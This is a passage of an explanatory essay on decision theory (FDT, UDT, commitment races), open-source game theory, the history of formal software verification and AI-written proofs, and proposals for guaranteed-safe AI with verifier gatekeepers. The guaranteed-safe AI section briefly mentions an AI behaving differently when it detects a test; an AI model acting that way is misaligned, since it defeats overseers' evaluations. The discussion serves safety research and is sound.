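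Schwarz, who refereed a paper on FDT by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal, set out the logical difficulties in *On Functional Decision Theory*. FDT recommends taking one box, so an agent that asks what would have happened if it had recommended both is supposing a mathematical falsehood, from which everything follows. If the agent accepts every consequence, as mathematicians do in a proof, it must conclude that the closed box would have been empty and would also have held a million dollars. If it accepts only some, its degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability. The supposition also leaves open whether FDT would still have given the same answers to all other problems. If not, an agent might choose an act here because of its advantages in some quite different problem.

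Defenders find the idea intuitive. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* compares the agent to a calculator and the predictor to someone predicting what it will show. If you predict that the calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, your answers agree because you are both computing the same function. This explains well why the agent's choice and the prediction are correlated, but not how to work out what the calculator would show for 34 + 43 if 34 + 42 were 77.

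Researchers also looked for a general test of what would have happened if a false supposition had been true. One proposal was that a statement would have been true if it has a much shorter proof from the supposition than its negation has. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a small program to challenge this proposal. Option 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other option pays 5. Nearly everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so option 1 would really pay 10.

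Suppose an agent picks option 1 only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that option 1 pays 10. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent picks option 1, it gets 0". If Q were provable and the agent picked option 1, it would also have proved that option 1 pays 10. The axioms would then imply that the agent doesn't pick option 1, although it does, so they would be inconsistent and option 1 would pay 0. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is therefore provable. The agent can never prove that option 1 pays 10, since that would lead to the same contradiction. On the proof-length test, then, option 1 would have paid 0, which seems plainly wrong.

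*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that treat their own actions as evidence about the world they are part of, including other agents that work similarly. This form of evidential decision theory aims to capture the core intuitions of FDT without logical counterfactuals, which the paper calls FDT's "most problematic element". The approach seems promising, but an agent that relies on evidence still needs sensible beliefs about actions it almost never takes, and those beliefs are what went wrong in the simulated market.

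### Defectors who do better

Some difficulties remain even when every calculation is easy. Dai found one in August 2009, the month he proposed UDT. In it, Omega runs a Prisoner's Dilemma among three AIs. Two follow Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), and you design the third. The TDT AIs may read your AI's code, but Omega then pairs two of the three at random without telling them which AI they are facing. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0.

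If you submit a causal decision theorist, which always defects, each of Omega's timeless AIs has an expected payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, because half the time it faces the other timeless AI, which will make the same choice. It would get only 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and your defector gets 6. If you had submitted a third timeless AI, you would have got only 5. The problem became known as 2TDT-1CDT.

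The same thing happens in larger populations. Suppose that 90% of agents are updateless, 10% are causal decision theorists, and nobody can tell them apart. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Updateless agents cooperate because they average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 that way, and would get only 1 if they all defected. The causal agents defect and average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. If the payoffs were numbers of offspring, the updateless share would fall from 90% to 84% in one generation.

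Yudkowsky replied to Dai that the example was outside the class of problems he had designed timeless decision theory for, because Omega's AIs respond to how your AI decides as well as to what it does. He also wondered whether timeless agents could refuse to cooperate once there were too many defectors, but was highly unsure. A reply in *Decision Theory Paradox*, about a similar game with three players, is that agents trying to have as many descendants as possible haven't failed if their share of the population shrinks. If they also care about later generations, they have a reason to defect whenever they can recognize that one of the players is a causal agent.

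These replies show that the updateless agents needn't be making a mistake by their own standards. But Dai had a more practical worry, that any of us might be in the position of the lone causal agent, who should be very careful not to become updateless or hand its decisions to an updateless AI.

### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Say each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. A driver who waits to see what the other does will always avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this can throw the steering wheel out of the window and get 5.

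Suppose each driver thinks there is a 90% chance that the other is the cautious type, who will swerve on seeing a commitment, and a 10% chance that the other has already committed. Committing to go straight has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5, and staying flexible has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Both drivers make this calculation, so they both commit and get −10. Exact copies would see that they were going to choose alike and would swerve, but drivers who only think along similar lines can't be sure that their choices will match.

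Daniel Kokotajlo described the general danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). If agents can observe one another's thoughts, nobody can bluff, and everyone is under constant pressure to commit before thinking any further. In a game of Chicken, just thinking about what the other driver will do can make you lose, because you may find out that they are going straight and then have to swerve.

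UDT seemed like the solution, since an updateless agent never lets new information spoil a good policy. In 2024 Martín Soto, who had worked on the question with fellow researcher Abram Demski, argued that this doesn't help. Letting your action depend on a piece of information helps you respond well to the situation, but others can exploit the dependence. You can prevent that by ignoring the information, but then you are stuck with a policy you chose when you knew less. Learning everything before deciding which information to use doesn't avoid the problem, because that decision would depend on everything you had learned, and others could exploit that too. According to Soto, no rule works for every prior, and agents with different priors will make different choices about which information to use, which will lead some of them to crash.

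Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents do learn. They react to news in the way their past selves would have wanted, so information can't hurt them unless somebody deliberately punishes them for having it. Soto agreed with this description, but answered that the past self still has to decide in advance which reactions to allow, and may decide badly. He also didn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem automatically, since getting smarter helps a player beat a human at Go but not a copy of itself.

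Soto seems to have the stronger argument, at least in theory. Yudkowsky's reply shows that an updateless agent does as well as possible according to its own prior, but so did the two drivers above. This doesn't settle how often real agents would have such unfortunate priors, and Soto allowed that practical fixes might make the problem much smaller.

Researchers have suggested a few fixes. One is to retaliate at random. In the example, if you go straight at least 2 times in 15 against a driver who has committed, that driver averages no more than 5 − 15 × 2/15 = 3 and gains nothing by bullying you. Your own average against bullies falls from 1 to about −0.5, so you have to be willing to accept that loss to deter them. Another fix is a compulsory delay before commitments become binding, during which everyone can see what the others intend and withdraw. Its proposers acknowledged that the delay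 would create new races, though they thought people could manage those.

### Blackmail, a bomb and the self

Philosophers who reject FDT mostly object to its verdicts, regardless of whether its mathematics works. In one of Schwarz's examples, you can escape ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer you will never meet again. Under FDT, you should not pay, because blackmailers who can predict you would leave you alone if you were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz calls this advice insane because you are already being blackmailed, but he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

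Yudkowsky and Soares would say that agents who follow FDT end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on how you count. Among people who are facing blackmail, those who pay do better, but if you also count how often people face blackmail, those who refuse may do better. And if somebody punishes agents for following FDT, those agents will do worse however you count. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes the last point precise. Its main result is that a theory called PDT outperforms both CDT and EDT, assuming that the agents' relevant beliefs are correct and that a decision theory affects their payoffs only through the acts it recommends.

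In another of Schwarz's cases, you are deciding whether to have children. You know they would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You also have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against children, you might never have been born. So FDT tells you to have them, and you will be miserable. Schwarz would rather build agents that follow CDT but care about others and have some pride. They would cooperate with their twins and defy blackmailers without any new theory.

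The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Will MacAskill's 2019 *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs is that if you know exactly what each option will give you, you should take the best one. Functional decision theory (FDT) breaks this rule in a case called Bomb, where you have to take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs you $100. Left contains a bomb, which you can see, and if you take it you will slowly burn to death. A predictor put the bomb there after predicting that you would take Right, and would have left the box empty if it had predicted Left. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT tells you to take Left even though, as *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* retells the story, you are the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict you again, so you can't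 gain anything from a reputation.

Defenders answer that taking Left is an excellent policy. It saves $100 almost every time, and the risk of death is only 1 in 10²⁴, so the bet would be worth taking even if you valued your life at nearly $10²⁶. One defender compared the person facing the bomb to a gambler who complains about a wise bet after an extremely unlikely loss. This is a good argument for adopting the policy beforehand. But MacAskill asks about someone who can already see the bomb, and it is hard to think of a neutral argument that would change either side's mind.

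Dai thinks cases like Bomb have some force when it comes to humans, and he blames the missing "me" in UDT's utility function. The predictor may work by simulating you, in which case you can't be sure when you see a bomb that you aren't the simulation. Under UDT, you should take Left for the sake of the real person, who will then find an empty box, but someone who cares only about whoever is looking at this bomb has no such reason to take it.

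The theory can't easily accommodate selfish preferences, because they are unstable. Suppose that someone will copy you tonight, and that tomorrow each of you will have a button that gives you $10 and takes $20 from the other. Today you want neither of you to press it, but tomorrow each of you will care only about yourself and press it, leaving you both $10 worse off. If you could rewrite your values today, you would remove the preference for yourself over your copy. Dai suspects that such preferences are irrelevant or undesirable in an AI, so a theory without them may suit machines, but it would be narrower than the theory that excited people in 2009.

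In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) doubts that Newcomb's problem called for a new theory. Neal shows that a merely good predictor could work from ordinary statistics, and in that case common sense and CDT both favor taking two boxes. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts, and on a functionalist view, which identifies a mind with what it does, the simulation would be conscious. You might then be the simulation, in which case your choice causes the predictor to fill the box and CDT recommends taking one. This argument seems to require that a simulated participant care how much money the real one gets, so the question of self-regard comes up here too.

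### One missing piece or several?

If Dai had a correct M, the five-and-ten problem would go away, because the agent would know what taking the $10 pays. M would also settle Schwarz's question about what to hold fixed when supposing that an algorithm had returned something else. It might solve Drescher's problem too, but only if it also specified how likely each mathematical fact was before the agent worked it out. Nearly every patch described here was meant to fix these three difficulties, which all involve the undefined term M.

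A correct M would only partly help with commitment races. It would tell each driver how a commitment affects the other, but drivers who start from different priors could still both commit. It would not help with 2TDT-1CDT, where the calculations are already correct, or with the problem of self-regard, which lies in the utility function. It also would not settle the dispute over the bomb, because the two sides agree about what FDT recommends and disagree about whether to do it. Solving logical counterfactuals therefore probably would not have finished UDT, though some people hoped it would.

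Dai's doubts about whether UDT is on the right track cover both kinds of difficulty. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists seven open problems, including logical counterfactuals, commitment races, 2TDT-1CDT and self-regard. Dai thinks MIRI should have presented FDT to philosophers as evidence that decision theory is harder than anyone had realized, rather than as a clear advance.

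In the shortform discussion, Dai called UDT a direction to explore and explained that he and others had been unable to find a rigorous version without serious open problems. He was no longer certain that a person should pay in counterfactual mugging, though he was more confident that we should build AIs that do. He had also stopped taking sides in an old disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether the theory should be evidential or causal, and said he was confused. By then he had mostly left decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works.

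Academic philosophers have been harder to interest. *Functional Decision Theory*, a hostile blog post, suggests that no more than a handful of academic decision theorists accept FDT. That doesn't show that the theory is wrong, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published a paper on it. But the philosopher who told Dai that he might be mistaken about the open problems had read the list of seven and found each one unclear, misguided or easy to answer.

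### Programs that read each other's code

One line of work from this period, now called *open-source game theory*, has held up well. It studies games between programs that can read each other's source code. The idea didn't originate with UDT; Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself makes cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But such a program will defect against a copy that differs by one comma. In 2014 a group including Yudkowsky and Fallenstein used Löb's theorem to remove this weakness.

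Their idea is easiest to see in DupocBot, a later program whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it doesn't find one. If the limit is high enough, DupocBot cooperates with its own copy, even though each has to prove that the other will find a proof. This works because if there is a short enough proof that DupocBot cooperates with its copy, DupocBot will find it and cooperate. Given that fact, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that such a proof exists. The same reasoning made another agent take the $5.

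DupocBot avoids UDT's central difficulty because it checks only what its opponent will do and doesn't evaluate what would have happened if it had chosen differently. For the same reason, it isn't a complete theory of choice. For example, it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would score higher.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) formalizes the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines. The paper settles several questions that Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open in 2022, at least for the proof system it uses.

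One question was what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must do opposite things. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because it would first have to prove, falsely, that the defector will cooperate. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The team also showed that a cleverer program, PrudentBot, can exist with limited computing power. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. Unlike DupocBot, it takes advantage of programs that always cooperate.

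Another open question, about how CupodBot fares against a program called CIMCIC, turned out to depend on an unsolved problem in logic. A program sometimes needs to prove that another program's search will fail. Such a proof may be longer than the search allows, but nobody knows by how much.

Cooperation of this kind also depends on information about the other program. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. When the programs could read each other's code, every population they tried ended in full cooperation. They then limited the programs' information about their opponents, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, every population defected at 0.47 and cooperated at 0.48. The agents in 2TDT-1CDT are at 0 on this scale, since they can't tell whom they are facing.

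The formalization also showed that a published example was wrong. Critch and colleagues had described a program, DIMCID, that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and had stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. It actually defects against every opponent. If DIMCID finds the proof, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the conditional true, whatever the opponent does. Löb's theorem then implies that the proof exists. This is the five-and-ten problem again, and Critch and colleagues missed it even though they were specialists who used Löb's theorem for their main results.

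## What became of the plan to prove software correct?

The proof checker that exposed the mistake about DIMCID comes from a much older research program. In the late 1960s, computer scientists began to hope that they could prove ordinary software correct instead of relying on tests. In *formal verification*, you write a *specification*, a precise statement of what a program is supposed to do, and then prove mathematically that the program does it. They hoped this one method would deal with every kind of bug, whether in payroll programs or in the software that runs nuclear power stations.

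### A proof about five lines of code

The British computer scientist Tony Hoare published a notation for such proofs in 1969. A *Hoare triple* has the form {P} C {Q}, where C is a piece of code and P and Q are statements about its variables. It means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. For example, {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} is correct because x := x + 1 increases x by 1.

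The following triple is about a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
{n ≥ 0}
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
{s = n(n + 1)/2}
```

A tester would try some values of n and check the sums. To prove the triple for every n, you need a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Here it is "s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n". At first s and i are both 0, so the invariant holds. Each pass raises i by 1 and adds the new i to s. In terms of the old i, s becomes i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. The loop stops when i is no longer less than n. Since i never exceeds n, it must then equal n, so s = n(n + 1)/2.

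The proof is sound, but the program can still go wrong. On a computer whose whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647, the sum is too large once n reaches 65,536. The specification also doesn't require n to keep its original value, so a program that just sets n and s to 0 satisfies s = n(n + 1)/2 too. Much of the later trouble with formal verification came from gaps like these, between the proof and the machine or between the specification and what people wanted.

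In the 1970s the case for proof looked strong. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, recalled estimates that professionally written programs reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines, any of which could in principle upset the whole system. Testing seemed unable to fix this because, as the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out, it can reveal bugs but never show that none remain.

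### The quarrel of 1979

The best-known attack on the program was *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). It argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, retold it, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. In one of its examples, an American and a Japanese team announced contradictory results about the same topological object. The teams exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese team reconsidered its result only after a third group had sided with the Americans.

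De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs would never get this treatment because they are too long and dull for anyone to read. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof. They added that a proof of one version might not carry over to the next, even if only one line had changed. They concluded that verification was "bound to fail".

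They also objected to relying on specifications. Someone has to turn an informal idea of what a program should do into a formal statement, and no proof can cover that step. Real specifications are also enormous. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. When a program fails during development, people change either the program or the specification to fit the other, so the two are no longer independent checks on each other.

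Finally, they worried that people who believe a system cannot fail will remove its safety margins. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, who had made no special provision for run-time errors because verified programs shouldn't have any.

Dijkstra had already answered a 1977 conference version of the paper in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He called the paper "very ugly" and its picture of verification a caricature, citing the suggestion that one line of program needs 66 lines of proof. He wrote that researchers did read and discuss one another's proofs, and that a good formal argument is the most concise way to convey why something is true. He also scoffed at the claim that the step from specification to program must stay informal, since people had formally derived programs from their specifications. This answered the 1977 wording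 well, but the 1979 version put the informal step earlier, between what people want and any formal statement of it, and Dijkstra's answer doesn't address that step.

The journal printed a letter from Leslie Lamport, an American computer scientist, as a rebuttal. In a later note on this *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport explained that he had actually been asking the journal to require some argument for the correctness of the algorithms it published. He thought that the paper contained excellent observations, but that it contrasted a reasonable engineering approach without verification with a view held only by verification's most naive supporters, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

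The philosopher James Fetzer renewed the attack in 1988, arguing that a proof concerns a program in the abstract, so it can't guarantee what a physical machine will do. Paulson (2025) replies in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that this argument only works against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing. Euclid's designers came close to thinking so, but someone who expects less of verification can accept Fetzer's point and continue to verify programs.

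### How software became reliable anyway

In 1996 Hoare, who had done as much as anyone to start the research program, reported that most of the predicted disasters had not happened and that the problem of program correctness had turned out to be "far less serious than predicted". Donald MacKenzie had analyzed several thousand deaths that could reliably be attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors accounted for only ten or so, most of them from a couple of cases in which cancer patients received the wrong dose of radiation. Telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code that engineers updated thousands of times a year, and very little of this software had a formal proof.

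Hoare gave most of the credit to methods that other engineers would recognize. Experienced designers reviewed a project at each stage and could send it back before anyone wrote code. Testing worked better than Dijkstra implied because a good test checks the people and methods as well as the product. A factory that finds a faulty part looks for the cause in the production line, and a software team can do the same.

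Even plain debugging, in which programmers fix each error as it appears, worked surprisingly well. Hoare compared it to swatting mosquitoes one at a time, which works only if a few of them do nearly all the biting. In a mature system, the circumstances that trigger a typical newly found error might not recur for 5,000 years. If users report 100 such errors a year, the system contains about 500,000 of them. At that rate, removing a fifth of them would take a thousand years, so it may be better to leave them alone.

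Programmers also built in more protection than they strictly needed. They wrote checks for situations that should never arise, and separate programs that looked for implausible data and reset it. Hoare reported that such programs could lengthen the average time between crashes from hours to months. De Millo and colleagues feared that verifiers would remove this kind of safety margin.

In the terms of this report, a baseline had beaten formal verification, but programmers who never proved anything about their code were still using ideas that came from trying to prove programs correct. Programmers had almost universally stopped jumping from one place in a program to another, and they let compilers check for mistakes such as adding a number to a name. Hoare traced both habits to research on how to reason about programs, including a theorem that persuaded managers at IBM that no program really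 needs jumps.

Hoare counted deaths, which are a narrow measure of harm. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues argue in *Role, cost, and complexity of software in the real-world* (2025) that the money lost in major software failures over the last 40 years justifies work on verification. The mosquito argument also assumes that people run into bugs by accident, but an attacker will search for an input that nobody would stumble on in 5,000 years and send it.

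### What proof delivered

Meanwhile, a few teams did what De Millo and colleagues had called impossible. One of them verified seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), seL4 had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Each line of code therefore required half a working day and 23 lines of proof. That ratio of proof to code is about a third of the one Dijkstra had dismissed as a caricature.

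The effort did improve security. DARPA, the US defense research agency, later had attackers try to break into systems that used verified components. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research program, reports that components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack, including on a manned helicopter.

CompCert is a verified compiler for the language C. A compiler translates code into instructions for a chip, so a bug in it can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof language Rocq.

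In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published a severe test of compilers. They generated random C programs, ran each through several compilers and compared the results. If a valid program gives different results with two compilers, at least one of the compilers is wrong. Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They found some in CompCert too, but in parts that the proof didn't cover. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages, but they found none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. This is unusually good evidence for a research program, because it came from outsiders who were trying to find errors.

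In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers have to stay in agreement even if some fail. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results. None was in the protocols that the systems' developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The five-line program has the same kinds of gaps on a smaller scale.

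Proof worked for the few who could afford it. At seL4's rate, proving a million-line program correct would take about 2,300 person-years. Kleppmann explains that for most systems, bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users rather than developers pay for most bugs.

### When AI started writing the proofs

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Language models were becoming good at writing proofs. The steps they make up do little harm, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model can try again. AI also increases the demand for proof because it writes code faster than people can review it.

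Early results in 2026 were encouraging. In February the company Theorem presented a verified translation, from Rocq into Lean, of all 1,276 statements in a textbook. It took about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents working on three real codebases, which are much less tidy than a textbook. The agents chose what to specify, wrote the specifications and proved over 1,200 theorems with almost no human labor. They found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

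The largest project so far came in October. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, worked with Theorem to verify 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*), which is 900 times the length of seL4's.

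The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*. In fuzzing, a small test program passes huge numbers of semi-random inputs to a library to try to make it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Fuzzing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

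The result applies only to a mathematical model of one type of chip, RISC-V, running Linux, and doesn't cover functions that the test programs never call. It also doesn't establish that the libraries do their jobs. An image library that turned every picture upside down could satisfy the theorem. But because the proofs are about compiled code, they remove one of the old gaps, the need to trust the compiler.

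The choice of property also explains how the project could cover so many libraries. "Doesn't crash" means nearly the same thing for every program, and the places to check came from the existing tests, so nobody had to work out 123 separate statements of what each library is for. Proving that a payroll program pays people correctly would still require someone to write down the pay rates.

### Cost and specification

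Most of the objections from 1979 were about either the cost of proofs or the difficulty of specifications, and they have aged differently.

| Objection | Concerns | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs are too long to write | cost | AI agents write them |
| Nobody will read the proofs | cost | A small program checks them |
| Each change may need a new proof | cost | Still true, but AI makes new proofs cheaper |
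| Real specifications are huge and incomplete | specification | Still true, except for general properties such as not crashing |
| The step from wish to specification is informal | specification | Still true |
| People adjust specification and program to fit each other | specification | Still true, and perhaps worse if one AI writes both |

De Millo and colleagues were wrong to predict that nobody would ever verify a working system, because they assumed verification would always be as difficult as it was then. As with neural networks, another research program that recovered after long neglect, the central idea changed less than the difficulty of carrying it out. Their argument about social processes has held up less well than their argument about specifications. Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof, but if the checker is reliable, people only have to read the theorem.

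Working verifiers mostly agree that verifying software doesn't settle whether it is correct. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalize some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but a run like this doesn't show whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model and specification that somebody chose. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks AI has already made formal verification mainstream, but still isn't reassured to hear that someone has verified their system.

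### Proving that an AI is safe

The most ambitious extension of the program applies it to AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose requiring developers of powerful AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. They argue that testing can't provide these guarantees because testers may miss a failure and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%.

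A guaranteed safe system has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a self-driving car, the world model might describe brakes, roads and the movements of pedestrians, and the specification might set a maximum probability of hitting someone.

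Ordinary verification often needs no world model, since whether a program returns the right sum depends only on the program. Verifying that an action won't hurt anyone requires one, because harm depends on what happens afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models from level 0, meaning no model, through models that human experts have fully audited, to models proven to follow from the laws of physics. Their scale for specifications ends at level 7, a complete account of everything humans might want in any context.

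A maintainer of Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing software, argued against this plan in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The speaker likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much for it. One complaint is that even a small AI model contains billions of numbers, far more than verification tools can handle. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good reply, which is that the verifier can check each output or plan without explaining the network that produced it.

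The more serious complaint is that the plan has only moved the problem of safety "around a bit", because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. The talk's example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines that make DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. The speaker estimated that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. The speaker would rather list the specific dangers and ask why each one would or wouldn't be a problem.

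Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their replies is that the guarantee can account for the model's errors. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the guarantee weakens quickly as plans get longer. If ε is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of safety for a 1,000-step plan is only about 37%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of about one in a million, which somebody has to justify.

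They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complex plans that endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I don't find this convincing. An attacker needs to predict the consequences of one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every way an action could do harm. The AI might also have an accurate model that no human could inspect.

Their last reply is stronger. Every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. If two engineers disagree about whether a system is safe, they can find the assumption they disagree about. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a proof might make people less inclined to question it.

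Specifications raise the same difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers routinely specify that a robot must avoid collisions or that a drone must stay in a safe region, but they acknowledge that other requirements are harder to specify. To require that a chatbot never give harmful advice, you would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice. You could instead require that it never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then you would need a reliable way to determine what it believes.

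For a general-purpose AI, the world model and the specification play much the same role as M, the undefined "mathematical intuition" in updateless decision theory. The rest of the framework is clear, but these two parts contain most of what made the original problem hard. The resemblance is weaker for narrow systems, where engineers have already built usable versions of both.

### ARIA changes its plans

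The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it. According to Ammann, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

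ARIA intended to give £18 million of the money to a nonprofit that would develop the specialized AI this required. The agency cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, so he thought most of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He had already decided that ARIA would probably turn down every applicant, and when he told colleagues this, one asked why they didn't just stop.

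The £18 million went to the program's other main strand, an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs. In the 2026 plan, Ammann, by then the program's director, says the program also changed direction because international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had become less likely. It would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

The first target of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet instead of private wires. On the programme's page, ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results.

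A firewall is far easier to specify than harm to humans, but neither Dalrymple nor Ammann gives that as a reason for the change, which would have been a concession to the critics. Dalrymple said that their confidence in the vision was unchanged and that he chose information technology because results come sooner there. The program still hopes to move on to energy grids, medical devices and clinical trials. But it has given up, at least for now, on demonstrating a gatekeeper that the world might agree to require.

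Researchers are now working on the specification problem too. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to check carefully. Part of the toolkit money therefore pays for software that helps people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases before they rely on a proof.

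## Why did enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders fade?

A safety specification about what an AI believes is useful only if someone can read those beliefs from the AI's internal activity. As a language model processes a word, it produces lists of thousands of numbers called *activations*. These are hard to interpret in the obvious way, one neuron at a time, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older vision model, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

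The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explored in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this is Korean") than it has neurons. Each feature gets a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons, instead of its own neuron.

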